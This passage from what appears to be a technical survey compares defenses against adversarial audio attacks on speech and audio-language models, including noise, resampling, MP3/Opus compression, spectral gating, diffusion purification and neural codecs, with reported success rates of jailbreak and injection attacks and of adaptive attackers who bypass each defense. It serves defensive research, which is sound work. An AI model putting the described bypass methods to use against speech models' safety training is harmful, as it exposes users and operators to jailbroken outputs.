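The team tested helpfulness on 100 harmless questions in a synthetic voice, covering tasks such as writing code, logical reasoning and rewriting text. At 30 dB, helpful answers fell from 81% to 69% for the Mistral model with extra safety training and from 42% to 30% for the Flan-T5 model. The paper's main text calls the effect not significant, and an appendix describes it as a loss of at most 15% for the stronger models. The Mistral model did lose about 15% of its helpful answers, but the Flan-T5 model lost 29%.

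With 100 questions, the sampling error is large. Treating the clean and noisy runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 24 points for the first drop, and from a 1-point gain to a 25-point loss for the second. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both runs used the same questions, but calculating it would require the results for each question. All three models scored lower at both noise levels, by 7 to 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

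The losses barely depended on the noise level. Averaged over the three models, they were 8 points at 60 dB and about 11 at 30 dB, where the noise has a thousand times the energy. If the noise caused these losses by covering up words, there should have been almost no loss at 60 dB. Perhaps the models' answers change with any small disturbance to the input, or the judge's grades vary from run to run. Repeating the clean test would help separate these explanations.

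Noise can also weaken a model's refusals. Peri and colleagues added random noise to 158 recordings that SpeechGPT had originally handled safely. SpeechGPT then gave a harmful answer in at least one of three tries for 20.3% of them at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB. Perturbations optimized on two of the team's own models caused harmful answers from SpeechGPT less often, at 6.3% and 10.4%. If the three tries were independent, the rate per try with random noise would be 7% or 8%. Here too the noise level made little difference, so some of these failures may come from randomness in how SpeechGPT generates its answers. A defender should check that the chosen noise doesn't make the model comply with harmful spoken requests that contain no attack.

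### Later tests on Qwen2-Audio and other models

*SPIRIT* contains the closest replication. Djanibekov and colleagues had synthetic voices, two female and one male, read 246 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio, and optimized a perturbation for each recording. Without a defense, 79.5% of the attacks succeeded. White noise at three levels, the last being the loudest, reduced that to 2.4%, 1.4% and 4.1%. As in the main *SpeechGuard* experiment, the attacker didn't prepare for the noise.

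The paper gives these noise levels as amplitudes of 5, 15 and 25 parts in 255. If the noise is uniform within those limits, the quietest setting has an SNR of about 19 dB and the loudest about 5 dB for speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1. Even the quietest is louder than anything Peri and colleagues tried, and it nearly tripled Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on clear speech. The paper judged answers with a string-matching program, which it acknowledges can count meaningless answers as safe. The replication therefore supports the claim that noise disrupts perturbations made for a single recording, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

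Noise is much less effective against perturbations that have to work on many recordings. *GRM* optimized one fixed pattern on 416 recordings, then tested it by adding it to the spectrograms of 104 others. On Qwen2-Audio, Gaussian noise lowered the attack's success rate from 92.3% to 91.4%, a difference of one request. A pattern that works with hundreds of different sentences can't depend on the exact values of any one waveform, which may be why noise hardly affected it. But the attacker in this study modifies the spectrogram directly, which someone sending a recording to a server can't do.

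In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen and colleagues tested white Gaussian noise against two kinds of attacker. When the attacker controlled the whole recording, noise reduced attack success more than either of two forms of compression did, but over 20% of attacks still worked. When the attacker could only play a sound after someone else's question, success stayed above 90%. This second attacker had no limit on loudness and had optimized the sound over several questions and varying delays. It also had an easier goal, which was to make the model reply with a fixed rude sentence, and some of the sounds worked before any optimization. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often noise would fail to prevent detailed harmful instructions.

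Studies disagree about whether noise alone jailbreaks Qwen2-Audio. Djanibekov and colleagues found no successes at their loudest setting. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a 27.2% success rate for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, slightly above the 24.4% for an optimized perturbation. Differences in the requests, instructions and judges could explain much of this disagreement. *GRM*, for example, includes a written instruction to comply and to begin by agreeing, and plain harmful speech already succeeds 19.2% of the time. Adding unoptimized noise to the spectrogram raised the rate to 21.2%, or two more requests out of 104. A defender who reports a success rate with noise also needs the rate for the same recordings without it.

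None of these studies reports a noise test on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Newer encoders may tolerate more noise, which would let a defender add louder noise, but the attacker's perturbation might then survive more noise as well.

The *SpeechGuard* figures give little reason to use noise louder than 48 dB against attackers who don't know about the defense. Louder noise does, however, force an attacker who knows about it to use a louder perturbation. Peri and colleagues tested this only at 24 dB, where they didn't measure helpfulness, so a defender considering that level would have to measure its effect on helpfulness in their own model.

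## Resampling, compressing and denoising the input

A defender can mask a perturbation with added noise, or remove parts of the recording that aren't needed to understand the speech, in the hope that the attack depends on them. Resampling removes high frequencies, lossy compression removes detail that listeners are unlikely to hear, and denoising removes quiet sound. Ordinary audio software does all three quickly. But unlike newly generated random noise, these programs change the same recording the same way every time, so an attacker who knows the settings can run them too and check which perturbations survive.

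### Resampling and filtering

A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sample rate. To go from 16,000 samples per second to 8,000, a program filters out everything above 4 kHz and then keeps every second sample. To return to 16,000, Qwen2-Audio's input rate, it calculates the missing samples from their neighbors, but the range from 4 to 8 kHz stays empty. The words remain understandable, as they do over a telephone, though "s" and "f" become harder to tell apart.

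If a perturbation consists of two equally strong tones at 1 kHz and 6 kHz, resampling the audio to 8 kHz and back deletes the 6 kHz tone and leaves the 1 kHz tone almost unchanged. The sample positions shift along the way, but this has little effect because a good resampler rebuilds the same wave below 4 kHz. Real perturbations spread over many frequencies. A waveform perturbation analyzed in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* had 70.1% of its energy below 4 kHz. Deleting the rest would lower the perturbation's amplitude by 16% and raise the signal-to-perturbation ratio by only about 1.5 dB.

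An attack may still fail after losing that little. In the band-deletion tests on Qwen2-Audio described earlier, removing only the highest of eight bands disabled most attacks. But those attackers hadn't prepared for the loss, and an attacker who expects the filter can keep the whole perturbation below 4 kHz.

Resampling helps only at rates below the model's own. Qwen2-Audio already discards everything above 8 kHz, so converting a recording to 24,000 samples per second and back adds no protection. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* tests resampling on the encoders that turn speech into discrete tokens. It picks 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 samples per second at random for each recording, which removes everything above 4, 5 or 6 kHz. The attacker can't predict the cutoff, but a perturbation below 4 kHz passes through at all three rates.

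*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), which concerns perturbations that mislead speaker recognition, lists two other simple operations. Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or median of its neighbors, which mostly weakens high frequencies. Quantization rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 0.01 and the perturbation moves each sample by 0.001, about nine in ten samples round to the same value as they would without it, and the rest change by 0.01. Like added noise, rounding therefore scrambles a faint perturbation more than it removes it.

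### MP3, AAC and Opus

A loud sound makes quieter sounds near it in time and frequency hard to hear. MP3 and AAC encoders use this effect to save space. They split a recording into short segments, measure the frequencies in each, and discard or coarsely store those that listeners wouldn't notice. Opus, which many calling and messaging services use, also gives more bits to the parts of the sound that matter most to listeners. The bit rate determines how much detail survives. An uncompressed 16-bit recording at 16,000 samples per second takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps), so MP3 uses a quarter as many bits at 64 kbps and one thirty-second as many at 8 kbps.

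These encoders tend to discard faint perturbations underneath speech, but not ones that listeners can easily hear. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) found that lossy compression made the perturbations in its denial-of-service attack on speech language models less effective. The paper also warns that such processing takes time, may degrade the speech, and may fail against an attacker who optimizes the perturbation with the processing in place.

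Speech recognition shows the damage to speech more clearly. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested attacks on two recognizers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, using 1,000 recordings of read English. The attacker tried to cause any transcription error, changed no sample by more than 0.1% of full volume, and didn't account for compression. The researchers then heavily compressed the attacked recordings. The table gives the word error rates.

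| Recording | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, uncompressed | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attacked, uncompressed | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attacked, then MP3 at 8 kbps | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacked, then Opus at 4.5 kbps | 19.2% | 16.7% |

Compression halved Whisper's errors but raised wav2vec 2.0's by more than half. The attack affected the two recognizers very differently, yet after compression both got between 16% and 20% of the words wrong, which suggests that compression itself caused most of the remaining errors. At these bit rates, compression helps only if the attack causes more errors than the codec does.

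A defender also can't count on compression when the attacker expects it. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* tested an attack designed to withstand compression and make a model output a chosen sentence. On Qwen2-Audio, it succeeded between 74% and 90% of the time after MP3 compression, depending on the bit rate, but only 2% of the time after AAC, so a good result with one codec doesn't reliably predict the result with another.

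### Spectral gating

A spectral gate is a simple denoiser. It divides the recording into cells, each covering a short time and a narrow range of frequencies. For each frequency range, it estimates the usual level of background noise, called the noise floor, and turns down every cell that doesn't rise far enough above it.

Suppose the gate silences cells with less than 2 units of energy. It removes a perturbation with 1.5 units in the pauses between words. In a cell where a vowel has 100 units, the total is about 101.5, so the gate lets both through. The soft "f" at the end of "off" may have only 1 unit in some cells, and the gate deletes those as well.

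Noise gating may work as a defense because it clears the quiet cells of the spectrogram, where encoders are most sensitive to small changes. But the result depends on the estimated noise floor, which usually comes from the recording itself. A steady hiss raises the estimate, so the gate removes much of it, but a speech-like sound can stay above the floor.

### Three defenses against one adversarial sound

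*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* compares resampling, spectral gating and a neural codec on Qwen2-Audio. The researchers optimized a four-second sound, with peaks limited to 10% of full volume, to make the model write "Hey Qwen", as if a user had spoken a wake phrase. They made the sound robust to shifts in time, background noise and missing frequency bands so it would still work after traveling through a room. They tested both the original file and a phone recording of it played from a laptop.

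The researchers chose defenses that changed the audio in ways they had not prepared it to withstand. They counted a run as a success for the attack if the model's output contained the target phrase.

| Defense | Setting | Original file | Re-recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| Change of sample rate | 0.8 or 1.2 times the original | 100% | 0% |
| Change of sample rate | 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 times the original | 0% | 0% |
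| Spectral gating | 25%, 50% or 75% noise reduction | 100% | 100% |
| Spectral gating | 100% noise reduction | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec | 1.5, 3, 6 or 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec | 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec, the neural codec, was the most effective of the three defenses. It stopped the re-recorded sound at every setting and the original file at every setting except the most detailed one. The other two defenses gave uneven results. Spectral gating had no effect until the researchers set it to full strength, possibly because a setting of 75% only reduces quiet cells to a quarter of their amplitude. Even at full strength, it stopped the original file in only three of ten runs.

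Each percentage comes from very little data. The paper describes ten runs for its attacks, each with a different random seed, and gives no separate number for the defense tests. The results are consistent with ten runs per cell, all with the same sound. If all ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. More runs would narrow that range, but they would still test only one sound with one target phrase.

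The resampling results are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state whether the researchers converted the audio back to 16,000 samples per second before giving it to the model. If they did, raising the rate to 1.4 times the original and lowering it again should have changed almost nothing, because no frequencies are lost. Yet the original file's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. More likely, the audio reached the model at the wrong speed and pitch, in which case these rows measure the effect of slowing down or speeding up the sound. A defender who did the same would also alter the user's voice.

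The re-recorded sound was more fragile than the original file under all three defenses. The loudspeaker, room and microphone had already distorted it, which may have left it barely effective. A service that accepts uploaded files should therefore give more weight to the column for the original file.

These recordings contained no spoken request, so the tests don't measure how intelligible speech remains. A bitrate of 1.5 kbps could block every attack but make ordinary questions hard to understand. The attacks aimed to make the model produce a harmless phrase that it had no reason to refuse, so they weren't jailbreaks.

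The researchers conclude that simple changes to the audio can counter their attack, but warn that an attacker who knows about a defense could design a sound to get past it. Their experiments with time shifts support this warning. A sound optimized without shifts failed when they shifted it, but one optimized with random shifts kept working. They did not test whether a sound could be optimized in the same way to get past resampling, gating or EnCodec.

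### Compression against a strong and a weak adversary

Chen and colleagues tested AAC and MP3 compression against their AudioJailbreak attack, along with the white noise already described, which they call audio turbulence. Their strong adversary controls the whole recording, like a user who wants harmful instructions from a model. Their weak adversary can only play a sound after someone else has finished speaking, and doesn't know in advance what that person will say or for how long.

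To allow for random variation in the models' answers, the researchers ran every attack ten times and calculated two success rates: the share of all runs that succeeded, and the share of requests for which at least one run succeeded. AAC and MP3 lowered the strong adversary's success, though less than noise did, and the second rate stayed above 20% with all three defenses. For the weak adversary, both rates stayed above 90%.

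The strong adversary's 20% could correspond to a rate of 2% per attempt, if each successful request worked only once in ten runs. But the 20% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying. Without a defense, that figure ranged from 46.4% to 100% across the eight models and five versions of the attack in the paper's main tests. The text doesn't name the model used in the defense tests, so the size of the reduction is unclear. It also gives no bit rates or noise level, which leaves open whether stronger compression would have worked better.

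The weak adversary probably did better because its goal, a fixed rude reply, was easier. The strong adversary succeeded only if a classifier labeled the model's answer as carrying out the harmful request. Chen and colleagues also suggest that safety training rarely covers the weak adversary's kind of manipulation.

The content of the sound may also matter. In the basic version of the weak attack, the added audio includes a spoken order to give that reply. MP3 and AAC preserve speech, so they preserve the order even if they damage the perturbation on top of it. Loudness probably doesn't explain the gap, because neither attacker had a practical limit on loudness in the main tests on individual requests.

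The 90% figure therefore applies to commands played into someone else's conversation, and not to requests for harmful instructions.

### Choosing a setting

Each of these defenses has a setting that controls its strength, such as a cutoff frequency, a bit rate or an amount of noise reduction. The best value depends on the model and the attack, so the defender has to find it by testing. They can start with a mild setting and strengthen it in steps, for example by lowering the MP3 bit rate from 64 to 8 kbps. They need to test each setting on three sets of recordings: harmful requests with an attack, the same requests without one, and ordinary speech. They can use the unattacked requests to check whether the processing itself weakens refusals.

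The defender then plots each setting's word error rate on ordinary speech against its attack success rate. Suppose that 64 kbps gives 4% word errors and 40% attack success, 32 kbps gives 5% and 12%, and 16 kbps gives 11% and 10%. Going from 64 to 32 kbps prevents 28 more attacks in a hundred and adds one wrong word in a hundred. Going on to 16 kbps prevents only two more attacks and adds six wrong words. If another codec gave 4% and 10% at some setting, the defender could drop both 32 and 16 kbps.

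For attacks that damage transcription, a raw error rate under attack combines the harm from the attacker with the harm from the defense. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), which tests a low-pass filter and a telephone-style compression method on a small Whisper model, separates the two by calculating how much of the attack's effect remains:

$$\text{retained attack power} = \frac{M(\text{attacked, defended}) - M(\text{clean, defended})}{M(\text{attacked, undefended}) - M(\text{clean, undefended})}$$

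Here M is any measure of the attack's effect, such as the word error rate. If an attack raises the error rate from 5% to 45% without a filter and from 15% to 35% with one, it retains 20/40, or half, of its power. The filter itself adds ten points to the error rate on clean speech. This increase needs to be reported separately, because a defense that ruined all speech would score close to zero, since an attack could hardly raise the error rate further.

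More processing isn't always safer, even ignoring its drawbacks for users. Prescott and colleagues varied how much detail three neural codecs preserved and measured recognizers' error rates on attacked speech. When the attacker ignored the codec, errors were often lowest at a middle setting, because coarser settings damaged the words and finer ones preserved more of the attack. When the attacker optimized through the codec, this low point largely disappeared, and for most combinations of codec and recognizer, errors leveled off or kept falling as the codec preserved more detail. A defender would therefore have little reason to prefer the middle setting against this second attacker.

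A setting can also look best by chance when each one is tested only a few times. If six settings all leave a true attack success rate of 10% and each is tested ten times, there is a 92% chance that at least one will show no successful attacks. The defender should therefore test the chosen setting again on new recordings before reporting an attack success rate.

The final test should include at least one type of attack that the defender did not use for tuning, because the chosen setting may suit only one kind of perturbation. For example, a low-pass filter tuned on perturbations that have most of their effect above 4 kHz will also stop new recordings of the same attack, but that result does not show whether the filter would stop an attack at lower frequencies. If all the tuning attacks played underneath the spoken request, the final test could include a sound played after it.

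## Rebuilding the speech with diffusion models, vocoders and neural codecs

Filters and compressors remove parts of a recording and leave the rest roughly unchanged. A defender can also replace the whole waveform with one generated by a model of natural speech. Developers train such models on ordinary recordings, so the models learn to reproduce the regularities of speech, not an attacker's additions. If the new waveform keeps the words but loses the perturbation, the attack fails.

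Three kinds of program can rebuild speech in this way. A diffusion model adds noise to the recording and then removes it in learned steps. A vocoder produces a waveform from a compact description, such as a mel spectrogram. A neural codec encodes the recording as discrete codes and decodes them again. All three must discard enough of the received recording to remove the perturbation, but keep enough that they don't have to generate missing speech.

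### Diffusion purification step by step

Developers train a diffusion model by adding known amounts of noise to clean recordings and teaching a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy recordings. The model can then generate new sound by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. A purifier instead adds a little noise to the received recording and runs only the last few steps.

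The steps have numbers from 1 to N, and a fixed schedule assigns each one a small noise variance β. The program doesn't have to add the noise one step at a time. It can jump straight to step n with

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_n = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_n)$$

Here x₀ is the received recording, including any perturbation, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number ᾱₙ is the share of the recording's energy that remains at step n. The program then works back to zero, one step at a time:

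$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_n, n)\right) + \sigma_n z$$

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The last term adds back a little new noise z, scaled by σₙ, so that the diffusion model generates one plausible recording rather than an average of many. The defender passes the result at step zero to the protected model.

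The defender's main choice is the step at which to stop adding noise. Suppose β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 200 steps, so βₙ = 0.0001n. At step 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.0001 = 0.01, where 1 is full volume. At step 3, ᾱ is 0.9999 × 0.9998 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.9994, and the standard deviation is √0.0006 ≈ 0.024. At step 10, it is 0.074.

If an attacker changes no sample by more than 0.002, the noise is five times as large as the perturbation at step 1 and twelve times as large at step 3. If the limit is 0.016, the noise at step 1 is too quiet to cover the perturbation, and the defender needs at least three steps. But for speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 20 dB at step 1 to 12 dB at step 3 and under 3 dB at step 10. At step 10, the soft consonants are well below the noise, so the network has to reconstruct them from the surrounding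 sound and may produce clear speech with a different word in it.

Even at step 1, the noise, at 20 dB, is louder than any that Peri and colleagues added to the input of their audio-language models. A diffusion purifier can use this much noise only because it removes most of it afterward.

### AudioPure on spoken digits

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted this method from images to audio as AudioPure in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They tested it on speech commands, with a small network that classifies one-second recordings of the digits zero to nine. Their main purifier works on the waveform and goes up to diffusion step 3. They also trained one that treats the mel spectrogram as an image.

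The table gives the percentage of recordings that the network classified correctly. The two white-box attackers knew about the defense and took 100 gradient steps. One could change each sample by at most 0.002, and the other could add a perturbation of limited total energy. The black-box attacker estimated gradients from repeated queries.

| Defense | No attack | White-box, limit per sample | White-box, limit on energy | Black-box |
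|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Filtering, smoothing or downsampling (five versions) | 99–100 | 1 | 0 | 16–24 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure on the waveform | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| AudioPure on the spectrogram | 99 | 71 | 49 | Not reported |

Simple filters gave no protection against attackers who expected them. Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked recordings to the training data, worked better, especially against the kind of attack the network had trained on. AudioPure beat it by 13 points on that attack and by 19 on the other, but lost three points on ordinary recordings. Against the black-box attacker, however, adversarial training did better by six points, although the paper's abstract says AudioPure did better there too.

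Purifying the spectrogram damaged fewer ordinary recordings than purifying the waveform, but it left the network much more vulnerable, especially to the attacker with an energy limit. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a spectrogram contains less information than a waveform. The two purifiers also used different diffusion models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation.

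These results depend on how well the attacker could compute gradients through the purifier. Each reverse step runs a deep network, and storing everything needed for an exact gradient takes a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues used a method that recalculates the intermediate steps in reverse order, so the attack could use the full gradient. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 attack steps. Because the purifier's noise differs on every run, they also averaged gradients over several runs, which barely lowered accuracy.

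They then varied the stopping step and the size of the attack. This table again gives the percentage classified correctly, but the attack used only ten gradient steps, which makes the defense look a little better than it is.

| Largest change per sample | No purifier | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
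| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

The best stopping point moves from step 1 to step 5 as the attack grows. At step 10, accuracy is between 63% and 68% whatever the size of the attack, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the purifier changing the digit.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of attacked and clean recordings never increases as the forward process adds noise, which means the two groups never become easier to tell apart. The same is true of recordings of "five" and recordings of "nine", so the theorem gives a reason to add noise but doesn't determine how much to add.

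A conventional neural denoiser was a much weaker defense than AudioPure. Wu and colleagues trained one on attacked digits, and it kept 98% accuracy on ordinary recordings but only 1% after 70 attack steps. Further training on attacks against the complete system raised accuracy under attack to 41% but lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings to 90%. AudioPure scored 84% on the same attack without being trained on any attacked recordings.

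AudioPure did less well on a second dataset, which had four spoken keywords and recordings of varying length. After the diffusion model was trained further on those keywords, the system correctly classified 91% of ordinary recordings and 61% of those attacked with only ten steps.

### Vocoders and noise in the mel spectrogram

A mel spectrogram discards phase and merges neighboring frequencies. A vocoder fills in the missing detail with what usually accompanies speech. This should remove a perturbation that depends on exact waveform values, but one that changes the energy in the mel bands will still be present in the vocoder's input.

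*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* uses mel-domain noise flooding, which adds random noise to the spectrogram before the vocoder converts it to audio. The researchers compared 100 attacked recordings with their originals and found the perturbations concentrated in the lower bands, so they added more noise there.

They tested it on DeepSpeech2, a speech recognizer, with 500 recordings of read English. The attacker knew the recognizer and the defense and tried to cause any transcription error. With no defense, the word error rate was 11.0% on clean speech and 87.9% under the strongest of three attacks with an energy limit. MelGAN, the first of two vocoders, lowered the rate under attack only to 84.2% by itself. With noise added to the spectrogram, the defense lowered it to 52.4% but raised the rate on clean speech to 16.0%.

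Against an attack with a ninth of the energy, MelGAN alone raised the error rate from 57.1% to 63.0%. With added noise, MelGAN lowered it to 31.0%, about the same as the 30.0% from adding noise to the waveform and averaging the recognizer's output over five copies. The spectrogram method was clearly better only against louder perturbations.

By contrast, the other vocoder, WaveGAN, cut the error rate under the strongest attack from 85.6% to 39.2% on 100 recordings, and adding noise to the spectrogram did not lower it further. WaveGAN takes a random input along with the spectrogram, so the attacker's gradients varied from run to run even without added noise. Some of its protection may therefore come from disrupting the attack's optimization rather than from removing perturbations.

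An attacker can reduce that confusion by averaging gradients. Averaging over just five runs of the MelGAN version with noise raised the error rate from 52.4% to 63.3%.

The researchers also had to retrain the recognizer because it handled the vocoders' audible artifacts badly. They trained it on 70% rebuilt and 30% original speech, all with added noise. The results therefore apply to a vocoder used with a recognizer adapted to it. A defender who can't retrain an audio-language model should expect a larger loss of accuracy on ordinary speech than these figures show.

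### How a codec's codes discard a perturbation

Like the models that turn sound into tokens, a neural codec encodes each short frame as a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list. Its decoder then produces a waveform from those entries. Many codecs use several lists, each approximating the error left by the previous one, so each additional list preserves more detail.

Rounding can remove a small perturbation completely. Suppose one number in a frame's vector is 0.62 and the nearest entries are 0.5 and 1.0. If the perturbation moves the number to 0.67, the codec still stores 0.5, and the decoder's output doesn't change. But if the original number was 0.74, a perturbation of 0.02 could push it past the midpoint of 0.75, and the codec would store 1.0. As with audio tokens, an attacker with access to the encoder can search for changes that cross such boundaries.

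A perturbation is less likely to survive when the codec has fewer codes. This is consistent with the earlier result that EnCodec stopped an adversarial sound at every setting except the most detailed. But the codes also have to describe the voice, and when a codec has too few to describe an unusual voice, it substitutes the closest combination available.

### Codecs, diffusion and plain noise in speaker verification

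*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The attacker tries to pass as someone else. The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system's threshold is set so that it wrongly accepts impostors at the same rate as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers. Random guessing gives 50%.

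The table shows the rates for one verifier, using interview recordings of celebrities and attacks of 50 gradient steps. The unaware attacker optimized against the verifier alone, while the aware attacker also used gradients through the purifier.

| Purifier | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
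| AudioPure, step 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| DAC codec | 1.70% | 18.85% | Not reported |
| SpeechTokenizer codec | 2.50% | 9.85% | Not reported |
| AcademiCodec codec | 5.35% | 8.65% | Not reported |
| Noise predictor, step 1 | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Noise predictor, step 2 | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

The codecs showed the expected trade-off between preserving speech and removing the attack. DAC preserved the speaker's voice best but also kept the most of the attack. AcademiCodec removed more of the attack but quadrupled the errors on ordinary recordings. None of the three codecs worked as well as plain noise against an attacker unaware of the defense. Bai and colleagues tested one configuration of each codec, so a different number of codes might have changed the ranking.

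Their main claim is that the added noise provides most of AudioPure's protection and that the slow denoising is largely unnecessary. When they skipped the denoising and passed the noisy recording directly to the verifier, the error rate under the unaware attack was 4.05%, compared with 3.85% for the full procedure. When they kept the forward step's slight reduction in volume but left out the noise, the rate was 69.35%, the same as with no defense.

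The last column of the table complicates that conclusion. Plain noise and AudioPure added about the same amount of noise, but an attacker who knew about the defense drove the error rate to 41.60% against plain noise and only 10.40% against AudioPure. The denoising network therefore helped mainly against attackers who accounted for the defense. It may remove perturbations that noise alone does not, or it may only make the gradients harder to use. Bai and colleagues don't describe averaging over repeated runs, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

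A one-step comparison is also an odd test of denoising, because in Wu and colleagues' formulas the reverse step adds as much new noise as the forward step put in. They set σ₁ equal to √β₁, so on the schedule in the worked example the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in both steps. That would explain why AudioPure's output was no cleaner than the noisy recordings. The ratio of speech to distortion on clean read speech was 14.9 dB for both. Another possible explanation is that the diffusion model, which came from the work on spoken digits, suits longer speech poorly.

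### Noise that a network chooses

If most of the protection comes from the noise, a defender might do better by choosing it carefully. Bai and colleagues' own method, the positive-incentive noise predictor, replaces part of the random noise with a signal that a network computes for each recording. They call noise "positive-incentive" when it makes the task easier.

To train the network, they attacked a large set of recordings and passed both the original and attacked versions through the predictor. They kept the verifier fixed and rewarded the network when the verifier scored both results as close matches to the original speaker. The network therefore learned to disrupt what the attack relied on while preserving the information the verifier used to recognize the speaker.

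With one step, this method lost less accuracy on ordinary recordings than AudioPure (1.75% compared with 2.90%) and lost little robustness to the attacks. The noise also damaged the words less. Whisper's transcripts of the attacked and purified interviews differed from its transcripts of the clean recordings in 6.2% of words, compared with 8.6% for AudioPure. A predictor trained on attacks against one verifier also protected three others, with error rates between 0.70% and 2.90% under attack.

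The defense's performance depends heavily on how the predicted noise is added to the recording. A simpler version that added it at full strength, without the diffusion schedule, had an error rate of 53.30% against an attacker who knew about the defense, which was worse than adding ordinary random noise.

Unlike AudioPure, the predictor needs attacked recordings and a model to train against. For speaker verification, the training target is clear because the purified voice should match the original. A predictor for an audio-language model would have to preserve the model's understanding of every possible request, and training it would require some way to measure whether it does.

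### Adjusting the strength to each recording

In Wu and colleagues' table, the best stopping step depends on the size of the attack, which a defender doesn't know in advance. Sample-specific noise injection, a 2025 method, tries to choose the step for each recording. It sets the step according to how much noise the diffusion model predicts in the recording as received, since an attacked recording should look less like the model's training data.

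Bai and colleagues combined it with AudioPure for speaker verification and saw no benefit. The error rate was 4.05% under the attack in the table above, compared with 3.85% for the fixed step, and processing took about 20 times as long. These attacks were all faint, and one step already dealt with them. Choosing the step per recording might help more where perturbations vary widely in loudness.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use the protected system's output to set the purification strength. That system detects synthetic speech, and the attacker adds a perturbation that makes a fake recording pass as real. Along with the attack, strong purification can easily remove the faint traces of speech synthesis that the detector depends on, so they trained their diffusion model on both real and synthetic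 speech.

The program first purifies the recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after. The score hardly changes for ordinary recordings but tends to drop sharply toward "fake" for attacked ones. If the drop exceeds a threshold set using ordinary recordings, the program purifies the original recording much more strongly, and the detector judges the result. Otherwise, the detector judges the unpurified recording.

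Against attackers who didn't know about the defense, this gate flagged at least 90% of attacked recordings. For AASIST, one of three detectors, an attack that limited the change to each audio sample raised the equal error rate from 1.17% to 61.92%. Purifying every recording at one fixed strength reduced it to 9.17%, and the gated version reduced it to 4.25%. The gated version also did less harm to ordinary recordings, with an error rate of 1.83%, compared with 4.11% for fixed-strength purification. Simply rounding the sample values did about as well against that attack, at 4.08%, but was less consistent across detectors and attacks.

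An attacker who knew about the gate could often avoid it. Kayhan and Yan optimized perturbations through the whole procedure, averaging over eight runs at each of 20 steps, and the gate then flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings. Many of the score drops were just below the threshold. AASIST's error rate was 25.00% with the gated purifier and 16.67% with rounding, each under an attack adapted to that defense. On a second detector, the gated purifier still did slightly better than rounding. This test used 120 real and 120 fake recordings, and a longer attack might be more effective.

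The light first pass alone took six to nine seconds per recording on a workstation graphics card, which is too slow for spoken conversation. The approach also requires a single score that can change. An audio-language model produces text, so a defender would have to construct that score, for example from the probability that the answer begins with a refusal.

### What happens to the voice, the mood and the background

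The clearest evidence on lost speaker detail comes from a study in which the attacker does the purifying. Some people add faint perturbations to recordings of their voice to stop software from cloning it. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could remove this protection and clone the voice anyway. They used 25 speakers, six cloning systems and three kinds of protection, and measured how often a speaker verification system accepted the clone as the real person.

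The verifiers accepted fewer than 20% of clones on average under each kind of protection. After AudioPure, they accepted about 60% to 65%, depending on the verifier. AudioPure removed much of the perturbation, but it also muffled the speech and removed some of what makes a voice recognizable. In the cloning systems' internal representations, different speakers moved closer together and each purified recording moved away from its original. Adding diffusion steps removed more of the perturbation at first, but further steps began to erase the differences between voices.

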